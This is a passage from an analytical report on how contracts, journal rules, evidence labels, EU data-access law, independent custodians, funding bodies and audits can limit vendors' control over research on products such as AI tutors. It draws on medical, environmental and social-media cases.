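A contract can give researchers the right to publish whatever they find. A good one would give the vendor a fixed period, say 30 days, to review the draft, and let it object only to the release of private information or trade secrets. The right to publish would cover every planned outcome, so that the vendor couldn't withhold some of the results. The contract would also stop the vendor from ending the trial early because the results look poor.

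A contract that gives the vendor no veto over publication prevents it from blocking a finished study, but the vendor can still decline to start a study, deliver the data late, or choose different researchers next time. The evidence that such contracts improve results is indirect. Nejstgaard's team linked exaggerated effects in medical trials to the funder's influence, but nobody seems to have compared otherwise similar trials with and without a veto.

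Contracts that deny vendors a veto over publication are among the easiest safeguards to justify, because an honest vendor gives up almost nothing by signing one. If a vendor insists on a veto, buyers have reason to suspect that it expects to block unfavorable results.

### Independent statisticians and the *JAMA* rule

In 2005 *JAMA*, a leading American medical journal, tightened its rules for company-sponsored trials. If the sponsor had also analysed the data, an academic statistician had to analyse them independently before *JAMA* would publish the trial. According to Policy & Medicine's *JAMA Drops Requirement for Independent Statistical Analysis for Industry Funded Trials* (2013), the rule followed several prominent trials with faulty analyses or incomplete results.

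Its editor at the time, Catherine DeAngelis, valued the accountability. Applied Clinical Trials quotes DeAngelis as saying that if anyone doubted the statistics, the editor could "call the dean" of the statistician's university and ask for a review. A drug company has no equivalent person for an editor to call.

There were rumours that drug companies would boycott the journal. *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies* (Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues, 2010) counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* and two rival journals for three years before the rule and three years after it.

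| Journal | Trials with industry support, before | Trials with industry support, after | All trials, before | All trials, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 | 63 | 178 | 133 |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 | 196 | 258 | 276 |
| *The Lancet* | 106 | 129 | 199 | 210 |

*JAMA* published 45 fewer trials after the rule, and industry-supported trials accounted for 44 of that drop. Both rival journals published more industry-supported trials. Wager and colleagues think companies probably sent their trials to other journals.

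The rule should have had the most effect on trials funded entirely by companies, but these fell only from 49 to 39. Trials with mixed funding fell from 23 to 5, even though academic statisticians usually analyse those anyway. Companies may have avoided *JAMA* altogether, or the journal's editors may have changed what they accepted. *JAMA* told the team that it had no acceptance rates by type of funding.

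No other major journal adopted the rule, and *JAMA* dropped it in June 2013, as American Medical News (2013) reported. Howard Bauchner, by then the editor, argued that better reporting standards and more data sharing had made trials easier to assess. He was only partly right, because readers can often see what a company planned to do with its data but can rarely check what it did. Of the 600 influential trials that Siena's team examined, 82% had a full protocol available and 74% an analysis plan, but only 4.5% mentioned sharing their analysis code, according to Applied Clinical Trials (2023).

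Nobody measured whether the rule made *JAMA*'s papers more accurate, which is what matters most. If the same trials appeared in other journals without the extra analysis, doctors were no better off. Similarly, if a single school district demanded outside analysis, vendors might take their trials to another district, though a large state would be harder to avoid.

For AI products, an independent statistician could catch a vendor that had dropped struggling students after the trial or switched to a more flattering outcome. But the statistician couldn't detect that students had been left out of the vendor's file from the start unless someone else supplied a class list. Readers should also check whether the outside statistician ran the whole analysis or only gave advice, since a report may call either one "independent."

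### Outcomes that someone else chooses and holds

If a study uses the district's own test as its main outcome, the vendor can't write easy questions or adjust the marking. This safeguard has some of the best evidence behind it, because programs tend to show much larger effects on tests made by their developers or the researchers than on independent tests.

It also reduces the first-look problem, as long as the district keeps the scores to itself for long enough. The order of events matters:

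1. The researchers register the plan.
2. The vendor hands over a complete usage file and can't change it afterwards.
3. The district adds the test scores, and the researchers run the analysis.

A vendor that doesn't know students' test scores when it exports the usage file can't easily leave out those who did badly. But it may be able to guess who they are. Amira listens to children read all year, so its maker has a fair idea which of them are improving before any district test. Researchers should therefore compare the usage file with the district's list of everyone who was offered the product.

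An outside test still leaves the vendor free to choose a favourable comparison group or recommend an unrealistic amount of use.

### What school evidence labels check

Few superintendents have time to read registrations and contracts, so many rely on labels. The main American labels are the four tiers of evidence in the Every Student Succeeds Act (ESSA), the 2015 law that governs federal funding for schools.

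| Tier | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Strong | At least one well-designed randomised trial with a significant positive effect |
| Moderate | At least one well-designed quasi-experiment with such an effect |
| Promising | At least one well-designed correlational study with such an effect, adjusted for selection bias |
| Demonstrates a rationale | A research-based reason to expect a benefit, and continuing efforts to study the effects |

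The ESSA definitions rank studies by design, regardless of who paid for a study, who held the data, who made the test or whether anyone registered a plan. When Amira Learning's website refers to a "Louisiana ESSA Study", readers can infer something from the initials about the kind of comparison Instructure made, but not who commissioned it.

One good study is enough for each of the top three tiers, so a vendor can qualify by publishing only the best of its trials. Under federal guidance, districts should also consider unfavourable findings, but they can do so only if those findings have been released.

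Clearinghouses review studies on behalf of schools, but they often disagree. *What Does 'Evidence-Based' Mean?* (Sparks, 2024) describes an analysis of ten clearinghouses and nearly 1,360 programs. Of those programs, 83% had a rating from only one clearinghouse. Where a program had several ratings, they were consistent less than a third of the time.

Five clearinghouses reviewed a peer-tutoring program called Peer-Assisted Learning Strategies and reached different verdicts. One recommended it, another called it promising, a third recommended the maths version, a fourth found neither the maths nor the reading version promising, and the fifth recommended the program for some purposes only. All five could defend their verdicts because they have different rules about sample sizes, outcomes and whether a study must be randomised, so a vendor can quote whichever verdict it likes best.

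Clearinghouses agreed more often that a program failed than that it worked, so a buyer can probably put more trust in two bad ratings than in one good one. Sparks also cites an earlier finding by Jean Stockard of the University of Oregon that half of the What Works Clearinghouse's program reports rested on a single study.

Paid certification usually checks something other than whether a product works. The non-profit Digital Promise, for example, certifies educational software for "research-based design". A vendor pays a fee and shows how research on learning shaped its product. This can screen out products designed without thought, but it doesn't require the vendor to show that students learned more.

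A district can make up for some of this by asking the vendor for a list of every trial it has started, with the date of each trial's plan and the date its test scores came in. The vendor could leave out a trial, but if the list is part of the contract, the omission would be a false statement to a customer.

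## Safeguards on who controls the data and the money

A vendor that signs a strict contract still holds the usage data and usually pays for the research. Some safeguards give control of the data, the funding or both to someone else, such as a regulator, a university or the school that bought the product. These safeguards cost more than registration and disclosure, and several are slow.

### Access required by law

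Companies that share their data voluntarily can stop sharing it, and X and Meta have withdrawn tools that researchers relied on. In *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, Boutopoulou (2026) asks who will now be able to establish independently whether measures such as Meta's default time limits for American teenagers work. Meta has agreed to these limits as part of a legal settlement, subject to a court's approval.

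The European Union's Digital Services Act replaces permission with a legal duty. Article 40 of the Act covers online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Researchers who want data that anyone can see on the service, such as public posts, apply to the company. For anything else they must become *vetted researchers*, and a public authority does the vetting. The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency's *FAQs* (2025) set out the procedure:

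1. The researcher applies to the regulator in their own EU country or in the country where the company has its EU base.
2. The regulator in the company's country makes the decision. For most of the largest platforms, that is Ireland's media regulator, Coimisiún na Meán.
3. Within 80 working days, the regulator either sends the company a formal request for the data or tells the researcher why it won't. It can extend the deadline if it gives reasons.
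4. The company can ask for changes, for example because the data do not exist. The regulator decides, sometimes after mediation.

Coimisiún na Meán's *Vetted Researcher Data Access* lists seven conditions. Researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data, request only the data they need, study risks to society in the EU, and publish their results free of charge. The company chooses neither the researchers nor the research question, which makes industrial selection much harder.

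The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation* (2025), which contains the detailed rules, gives examples of data that researchers can request, including what individual users saw and did, the data behind recommendations, and the results of A/B tests. In these tests, a company shows different versions of its product to different users and compares the results. People outside the company may otherwise never learn of these experiments, so a right to see them would make selective release harder.

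But researchers have to know what to ask for. The rules require companies to publish catalogues of their data but allow the catalogues to be incomplete. Katrin Weller of GESIS, a German social science institute, told a conference in September 2026 that the catalogues so far were underdeveloped and superficial, according to *Making Meaningful Use of the EU's Digital Services Act* (Bruns, 2026). Researchers therefore have to guess which records a company keeps.

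### The first year of requests

A team that included Catalina Goanta and Anda Iamnitchi requested TikTok data on paid political content in Romania's 2024 presidential election. They applied on 28 October 2025, the day the application portal opened. The Irish regulator rejected the request on 19 February 2026 because it did not meet five of the seven conditions.

Goanta and Iamnitchi (2026) acknowledge in *If at first you don't succeed* that they applied through the Dutch regulator without realising that its assessment was only advice to the Irish one. They also could not prove that they worked at universities, because their documents were not in one of the Irish regulator's languages. They advise applicants to treat a request as a legal procedure and to involve their university's lawyers, security staff and data protection officer from the start.

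Two members of the team had taken part in a European Research Council pilot on how Article 40 should work, so inexperience doesn't fully explain the result. Researchers from an 18-month pilot supported by the same council had already warned in *Research Opportunities and Challenges of the EU’s Digital Services Act* (2025) that significant barriers remained.

The European Commission's *Commission holds roundtable on data access for vetted researchers* (2026) reported that regulators had received 49 applications for data access by 19 May 2026. *First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reported that a Commission official said that month that nobody had obtained data yet but that the process was improving. In mid-September, Weller said that regulators had still not approved any applications.

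Researchers may still face obstacles after approval. According to a legal briefing on Mondaq, a company that thinks a researcher is entitled to no data at all may have to challenge the request through Ireland's broadcasting law. Companies can also ask for amendments and mediation. If each step takes a few months, researchers could easily wait two years for their data, as they did with Social Science One.

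The easier route, for public data, has had problems too. Germany's Weizenbaum Institute describes inconsistent forms, stalled requests and poor data in the route's first year. In December 2025 the Commission fined X €120 million, partly for obstructing researchers' access to public data.

### ChatGPT joins the list

Article 40 now applies to an AI chatbot. On 31 August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT to the list of services with extra duties. It is the first chatbot on the list, according to Stanciuc's *ChatGPT becomes the first AI chatbot designated under the DSA* (2026). The Act has no category for chatbots, so the Commission classed it as a search engine. The Commission reasoned that ChatGPT answers users' queries, including by searching the web, according to Xinhua's *EU puts ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under additional regulatory requirements* (2026).

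Southern (2026) notes in *ChatGPT Is Now A "Very Large Online Search Engine" In The EU* that OpenAI had reported about 159.1 million monthly users of ChatGPT's search in the EU, more than three times the threshold for that designation. The extra duties that come with the designation apply by January 2027, according to the European Commission's *Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*.

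The Act's data-access rules will be of limited help to buyers of AI products, because researchers may request data only to study *systemic risks*, such as illegal content, harm to minors or damage to people's health, and the measures companies take against them. A study of whether ChatGPT harms teenagers' well-being clearly qualifies, but one of whether it teaches them algebra probably doesn't, unless the researchers can present poor learning as a harm to minors. A reading tutor with a few hundred thousand pupils is far too small for the Act to cover.

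The company also still produces the data. The rules help a little by requiring companies to supply documentation such as changelogs, which record when a system changed. A changelog of Meta's 63 emergency measures would have helped readers of the 2020 election experiments. But the Act gives researchers no routine way to confirm that a data file is complete.

### Yale and the bone-graft trials

A company can instead give its records to an independent custodian, which decides who may analyse them. The best-known case concerns Infuse, which the American device maker Medtronic began selling in 2002. Surgeons use it to fuse bones in the spine. It contains rhBMP-2, a protein that makes bone grow, so they don't have to cut a graft from the patient's hip.

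Thirteen papers on company-funded trials covered 780 patients who received the protein, and reported no complications caused by it. If that were right, the true risk would very probably be below 0.4%, because when something never happens in *n* patients, the upper limit of the 95% interval is about 3 ÷ *n*. In 2011 Eugene Carragee, a Stanford surgeon, and two colleagues compared the papers with regulators' files and other evidence, and estimated the risk at 10% to 50%, depending on the operation.

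Two months later Medtronic agreed to give Yale University its full trial data and $2.5 million. Yale's Open Data Access (YODA) project chose two teams, one at the University of York in England and one at Oregon Health & Science University. They worked separately from the same patient records, and Medtronic had no control over their conclusions. The *Annals of Internal Medicine* published both reviews in 2013.

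| Protein compared with a hip graft | York | Oregon |
|---|---|---|
| Bone fusion after two years | 12% more likely | Similar |
| Pain and disability after two years | Slightly better, by too little to matter to patients | Similar |
| Harms soon after surgery | More pain | More wound and swallowing problems after neck surgery |
| Risk of cancer | 1.98 times as high (95% interval 0.86 to 4.54) | 3.45 times as high (1.98 to 6.00) |

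Neither team found a benefit that patients would notice. The Oregon team concluded that the early papers had misrepresented the product by reporting results selectively, publishing some of them twice and under-reporting harms. In a separate comparison in the *BMJ*, the York researchers found that the papers contained only part of the safety data that Medtronic had collected.

The reviews did not support every criticism. In the Oregon analysis, 77% to 93% of patients had an adverse event within two years of lower-back surgery, but the overall risk was about the same with the protein as with a hip graft. The early papers misled surgeons mainly about particular harms and how much the protein helped.

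The teams disagreed about cancer even though neither had a product to sell. Few patients in the trials developed cancer, so modest differences in which trials and periods a team combined could change the estimate a lot. A buyer who sees a vendor and a critic disagree by this much should therefore not assume that one of them is cheating.

The exercise took almost two years, and its results came 11 years after Infuse went on sale. Custodians can remove a company's control over analysis and publication, but they can't change how the data were collected. Medtronic had designed the trials and decided what doctors would record, and doctors and patients generally knew who had received the protein. Medtronic also handed over the data voluntarily, after a public scandal, and companies under less pressure can refuse.

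A university could hold an AI tutor's logs in the same way and give them to two teams. The logs keep growing, unlike the data from a completed drug trial, so the university would need regular deliveries. It would also need a record of which version of the product each student used.

### Secure research rooms

A custodian can let researchers analyse data without sending them a copy. Statistical agencies have long done this with confidential records, using a controlled room or a locked-down remote connection. The US Census Bureau runs a network of secure research centres, mostly at universities. Researchers submit a proposal, pass a background check and swear to protect the data for life. They face up to five years in prison if they break that oath. They can analyse individual records, but staff check every table before releasing it. Staff would withhold, for example, a table showing that three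 pupils in one school asked a chatbot about self-harm.

The French centre that receives Instagram records in Meta's well-being programme works on similar principles. Under the EU's rules, a regulator can require a secure environment run by either the company or a third party. A third party is the better choice, because a company that runs the environment may be able to see which analyses the researchers are trying.

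For chatbots, a secure room would let outsiders check an AI model's labels against the conversations, which the teams in Anthropic's pilot could not do. Outsiders could estimate the accuracy of a yes-or-no label to within about five percentage points by reading 400 randomly chosen conversations, or 0.16% of the 250,000 each team studied. For a rare label such as distress, they would need a separate sample of the conversations that received it.

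Secure rooms are expensive to run, and approval to use census data can take many months. They also restrict who can check a finding, because a reader who doubts it must apply for access too. A secure room also does not guarantee that the data file is complete.

### Logs that the customer holds

Schools, hospitals and employers can avoid some of the delay by keeping the records themselves. The contract would require the vendor to send the raw logs every night, in a documented format, instead of a summary at the end of the year. Nightly delivery would prevent the vendor from adjusting September's logs after seeing the spring test scores.

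Researchers can test a vendor's product on data that the vendor doesn't control. The University of Michigan, for example, tested Epic's sepsis model on records the university already held. Some of the tools needed to study general chatbots this way already exist, because OpenAI and Anthropic let certain business customers export their staff's conversations for legal and security checks.

The district needs people who can store and analyse the files, and one district may have too few students to learn much. Suppose it compares 250 students who have an AI tutor with 250 who don't. If chance assigned each student individually, the margin of error would be:

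1.96 × √(1/250 + 1/250) ≈ 0.18 SD

That is three times the overall effect in the Khanmigo trial. If ten such districts pooled their results, the margin would fall to about 0.06 SD, so states or groups of districts are better placed to do this than a single small district.

Customers have biases too. A superintendent who persuaded the school board to buy an AI tutor has a reason to avoid announcing that it failed. Pupils and employees may also write differently if their school or employer can read their chats, so the customer could keep only the records of minutes of use, logins and exercises completed, and leave the text of the chats with a custodian.

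The vendor still decides what counts as an event in the log. But a customer that has the raw events can apply its own definition of an active user and see how much the result changes.

### Legal protection for independent collection

Users can supply a second set of records, but companies may try to stop researchers from collecting them. In 2021 Facebook shut down the accounts of New York University researchers who ran the Ad Observatory, a project in which volunteers installed a browser extension that copied the political advertisements Facebook showed them. The researchers had used these copies to find flaws in Facebook's public archive of advertisements.

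Facebook said that a settlement with the US Federal Trade Commission required it to protect privacy. A senior Commission official then wrote to Facebook that the settlement did not require this. Facebook had some reason to worry about privacy, since the data in the Cambridge Analytica scandal had come from an academic's app. But the Ad Observatory's volunteers had agreed to take part, and its extension was designed to collect advertisements, not their friends' posts.

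The legal protection that Nicholas proposes for tools that collect AI chats could cover researchers who obtain consent, store the data safely and publish their methods, even if they ignore a company's terms of use. It would also need to stop companies from closing researchers' accounts, because a researcher who wins in court can still lose access.

This costs governments little, and it means projects such as the AI Observatory don't have to depend on the goodwill of the companies they study. It doesn't make the people who donate their chats typical of all users. A browser extension also misses whatever people type into a phone app, and chats on phones may be shorter or more personal than those on a laptop.

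### Industry money that industry does not spend

The Health Effects Institute in Boston shows how companies can pay for research without choosing who does it. The US Environmental Protection Agency and the motor industry set it up in 1980 to study the health effects of vehicle emissions, and each agreed to pay half of the institute's core budget. Its board is independent of both. One committee of scientists chooses the projects, and a separate committee reviews the results. The institute publishes its findings whether or not they suit its funders.

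The institute faced its hardest test in the late 1990s. Two large American studies had linked fine particles in the air to earlier death, and the government was citing the studies to justify stricter limits. Industry groups demanded the raw data. Harvard, which had run one of the studies, refused because it had promised participants confidentiality, but then asked the institute to organise an independent reanalysis.

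The institute chose a team led by Daniel Krewski of the University of Ottawa. The team first checked samples of the original questionnaires and death certificates against the dataset. It found that a programming mistake had cut short the follow-up of some participants in the Harvard study, but correcting it barely changed the results. The death rate in the most polluted city was 26% higher than in the least polluted city in the original study, and 28% higher in the reanalysis, published in 2000.

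Carmakers helped pay for research that strengthened the case for regulating them. This is only one example, but a funder with real control would have tried to prevent such a result.

Pooling companies' money would not have been enough to make the Health Effects Institute independent. Starting in the 1950s, American tobacco companies jointly funded a research council that they presented as independent, while their lawyers steered money to projects that might help the industry in court. Unlike that council, the Health Effects Institute has a public funder with opposing interests, and companies have no say in which projects it funds.

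A similar body for AI tutors might charge each vendor a small levy on its sales. At $15 per student, roughly what Hamilton County paid for Khan Academy's product, a 2% levy on sales covering a million students would raise $300,000 a year. That would pay for little more than a modest trial, so the body would need many vendors, a higher levy or public money.

An individual vendor could no longer reward researchers whose methods favoured its product. Vendors as a group might still prefer some topics, and would probably rather see AI tutors compared with worksheets than with human tutors. Unless the law made the levy compulsory, they could also threaten to stop paying. The institute's money would not give anyone access to the vendor's logs, so it needs to come with a right to that data.

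### Checking that the records are complete

Regulators, universities and customers that take over a vendor's data can check only what the vendor recorded and handed over, as Social Science One's researchers learned.

To find missing people, an auditor has to start from a list that the vendor did not write. Suppose a district offers a tutor to 10,000 students, and the vendor's file leaves out 5% of them. If the auditor picks 100 students from the district's own list and looks for each in the file, the chance of finding at least one missing is:

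1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰ ≈ 99%

An auditor who picks 100 students from the vendor's file cannot find any who are missing from it. If only 1% of the students on the district's list are missing from the file, a random sample of 100 from that list has a 63% chance of including at least one of them, so the district should compare the two lists in full if it can.

A class list can reveal missing students but not missing sessions. For those, the auditor could use other second records:

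- Volunteers can note when they use the tutor, or save their chats, and then look for the same sessions in the vendor's file.
- Invoices give another count of users if the vendor charges by the student. A vendor has little reason to undercount the people it bills for.
- Many AI tutors run on another company's model and pay according to how much text it processes. That company's bills show roughly how much use there was in total, though not which students it came from.

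None of these three checks is perfect. A volunteer may forget a session, and a bill may include the vendor's own testing. But if a vendor accidentally dropped a tenth of its records, the rest would probably not match all three.

The vendor can also publish a *cryptographic hash* of each day's log, a short code calculated from the file. Changing even one minute in the log would produce a different code, so a custodian could detect later editing. The custodian could not use the hash to detect sessions that the software never stored or that the vendor deleted before calculating it.

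Finding such gaps may require inspecting the source. US drug inspectors visit clinics and compare the patients in a trial's data with the clinic's own charts. In a study of the antibiotic Ketek with about 24,000 patients, they inspected the doctor who had enrolled the most patients, more than 400, and found that the doctor had invented some of them. Statisticians working only from the finished dataset could easily have missed this.

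Under the Digital Services Act, large online platforms in the EU already undergo yearly outside audits of how they handle risks. In *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, Scott and Jahangir (2026) find the published documents long and often hard to understand, and they have helped build a searchable library of them. The Act entitles auditors to see the company's data and premises, access that researchers lack. But the company chooses and pays its auditor, who checks whether the company meets its legal duties, not whether a particular research file is complete.

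Regulators could add that task. An auditor could watch the vendor extract a file, compare its totals with the live system and sign a statement of what the file leaves out. A vendor of school software could offer the same check to a state. The state should choose the auditor, even if the vendor pays, to avoid another form of dependence.

### Privacy, cost, trade secrets and recording less

The best objection to giving outsiders whole conversations is that sharing the data creates more chances for it to leak, and that pupils did not agree to become research subjects when their school bought an AI tutor. This objection applies much less to minutes of use and logins, or to summaries like those that passed the privacy test in Anthropic's pilot. Where researchers need conversations, they can read a small sample in a secure room.

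Cost is a stronger objection for small vendors than for large ones. A start-up serving three school districts can't pay for a custodian, an auditor and a research levy, and requiring all three by law might leave big companies with less competition. The requirements should grow with the number of users. For a small vendor, a nightly export and a comparison with the class list would cover most of what a buyer needs.

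The European Centre for Algorithmic Transparency explains that commercial concerns such as trade secrets are a reason to change how researchers see the data, for instance by adding security, but not automatic grounds for refusing a request under the Act. Buyers could adopt the same rule. A vendor may reasonably keep its model's instructions from competitors, but that reason does not apply to a custodian bound by confidentiality. Companies also weaken this objection when they sell data. According to Bruns, platforms told the EU that their data were too sensitive to trust to researchers, although they regularly sell such data.

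The hardest objection to answer is that access rules may lead vendors to record less. If outsiders can demand any record that exists, a company's lawyers may advise it not to create embarrassing ones, as Meta's lawyers allegedly did with research on children who used its headsets. Under Article 40, a company can answer a request by showing that the data do not exist. Privacy law also encourages companies to keep less data, so a vendor may have a good reason to delete records that researchers want.

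Vendors can't take this very far, because they need usage records to send bills, fix faults and improve the product. Contracts can also list the minimum that a vendor must store, such as every login, the version of the product in use and every change to it. The list should leave out the text of children's chats unless a study needs it.

Buyers can also encourage vendors to supply complete records by assuming the worst about any that are missing. Suppose 100 students start a course with an AI tutor, and the vendor has final quiz results for 80 of them, of whom 60 passed. The vendor will report a pass rate of 75%. If the missing 20 all failed, the true rate is 60%, and if they all passed, it is 80%. A buyer who plans around 60% gives the vendor a reason to find the other 20 results.
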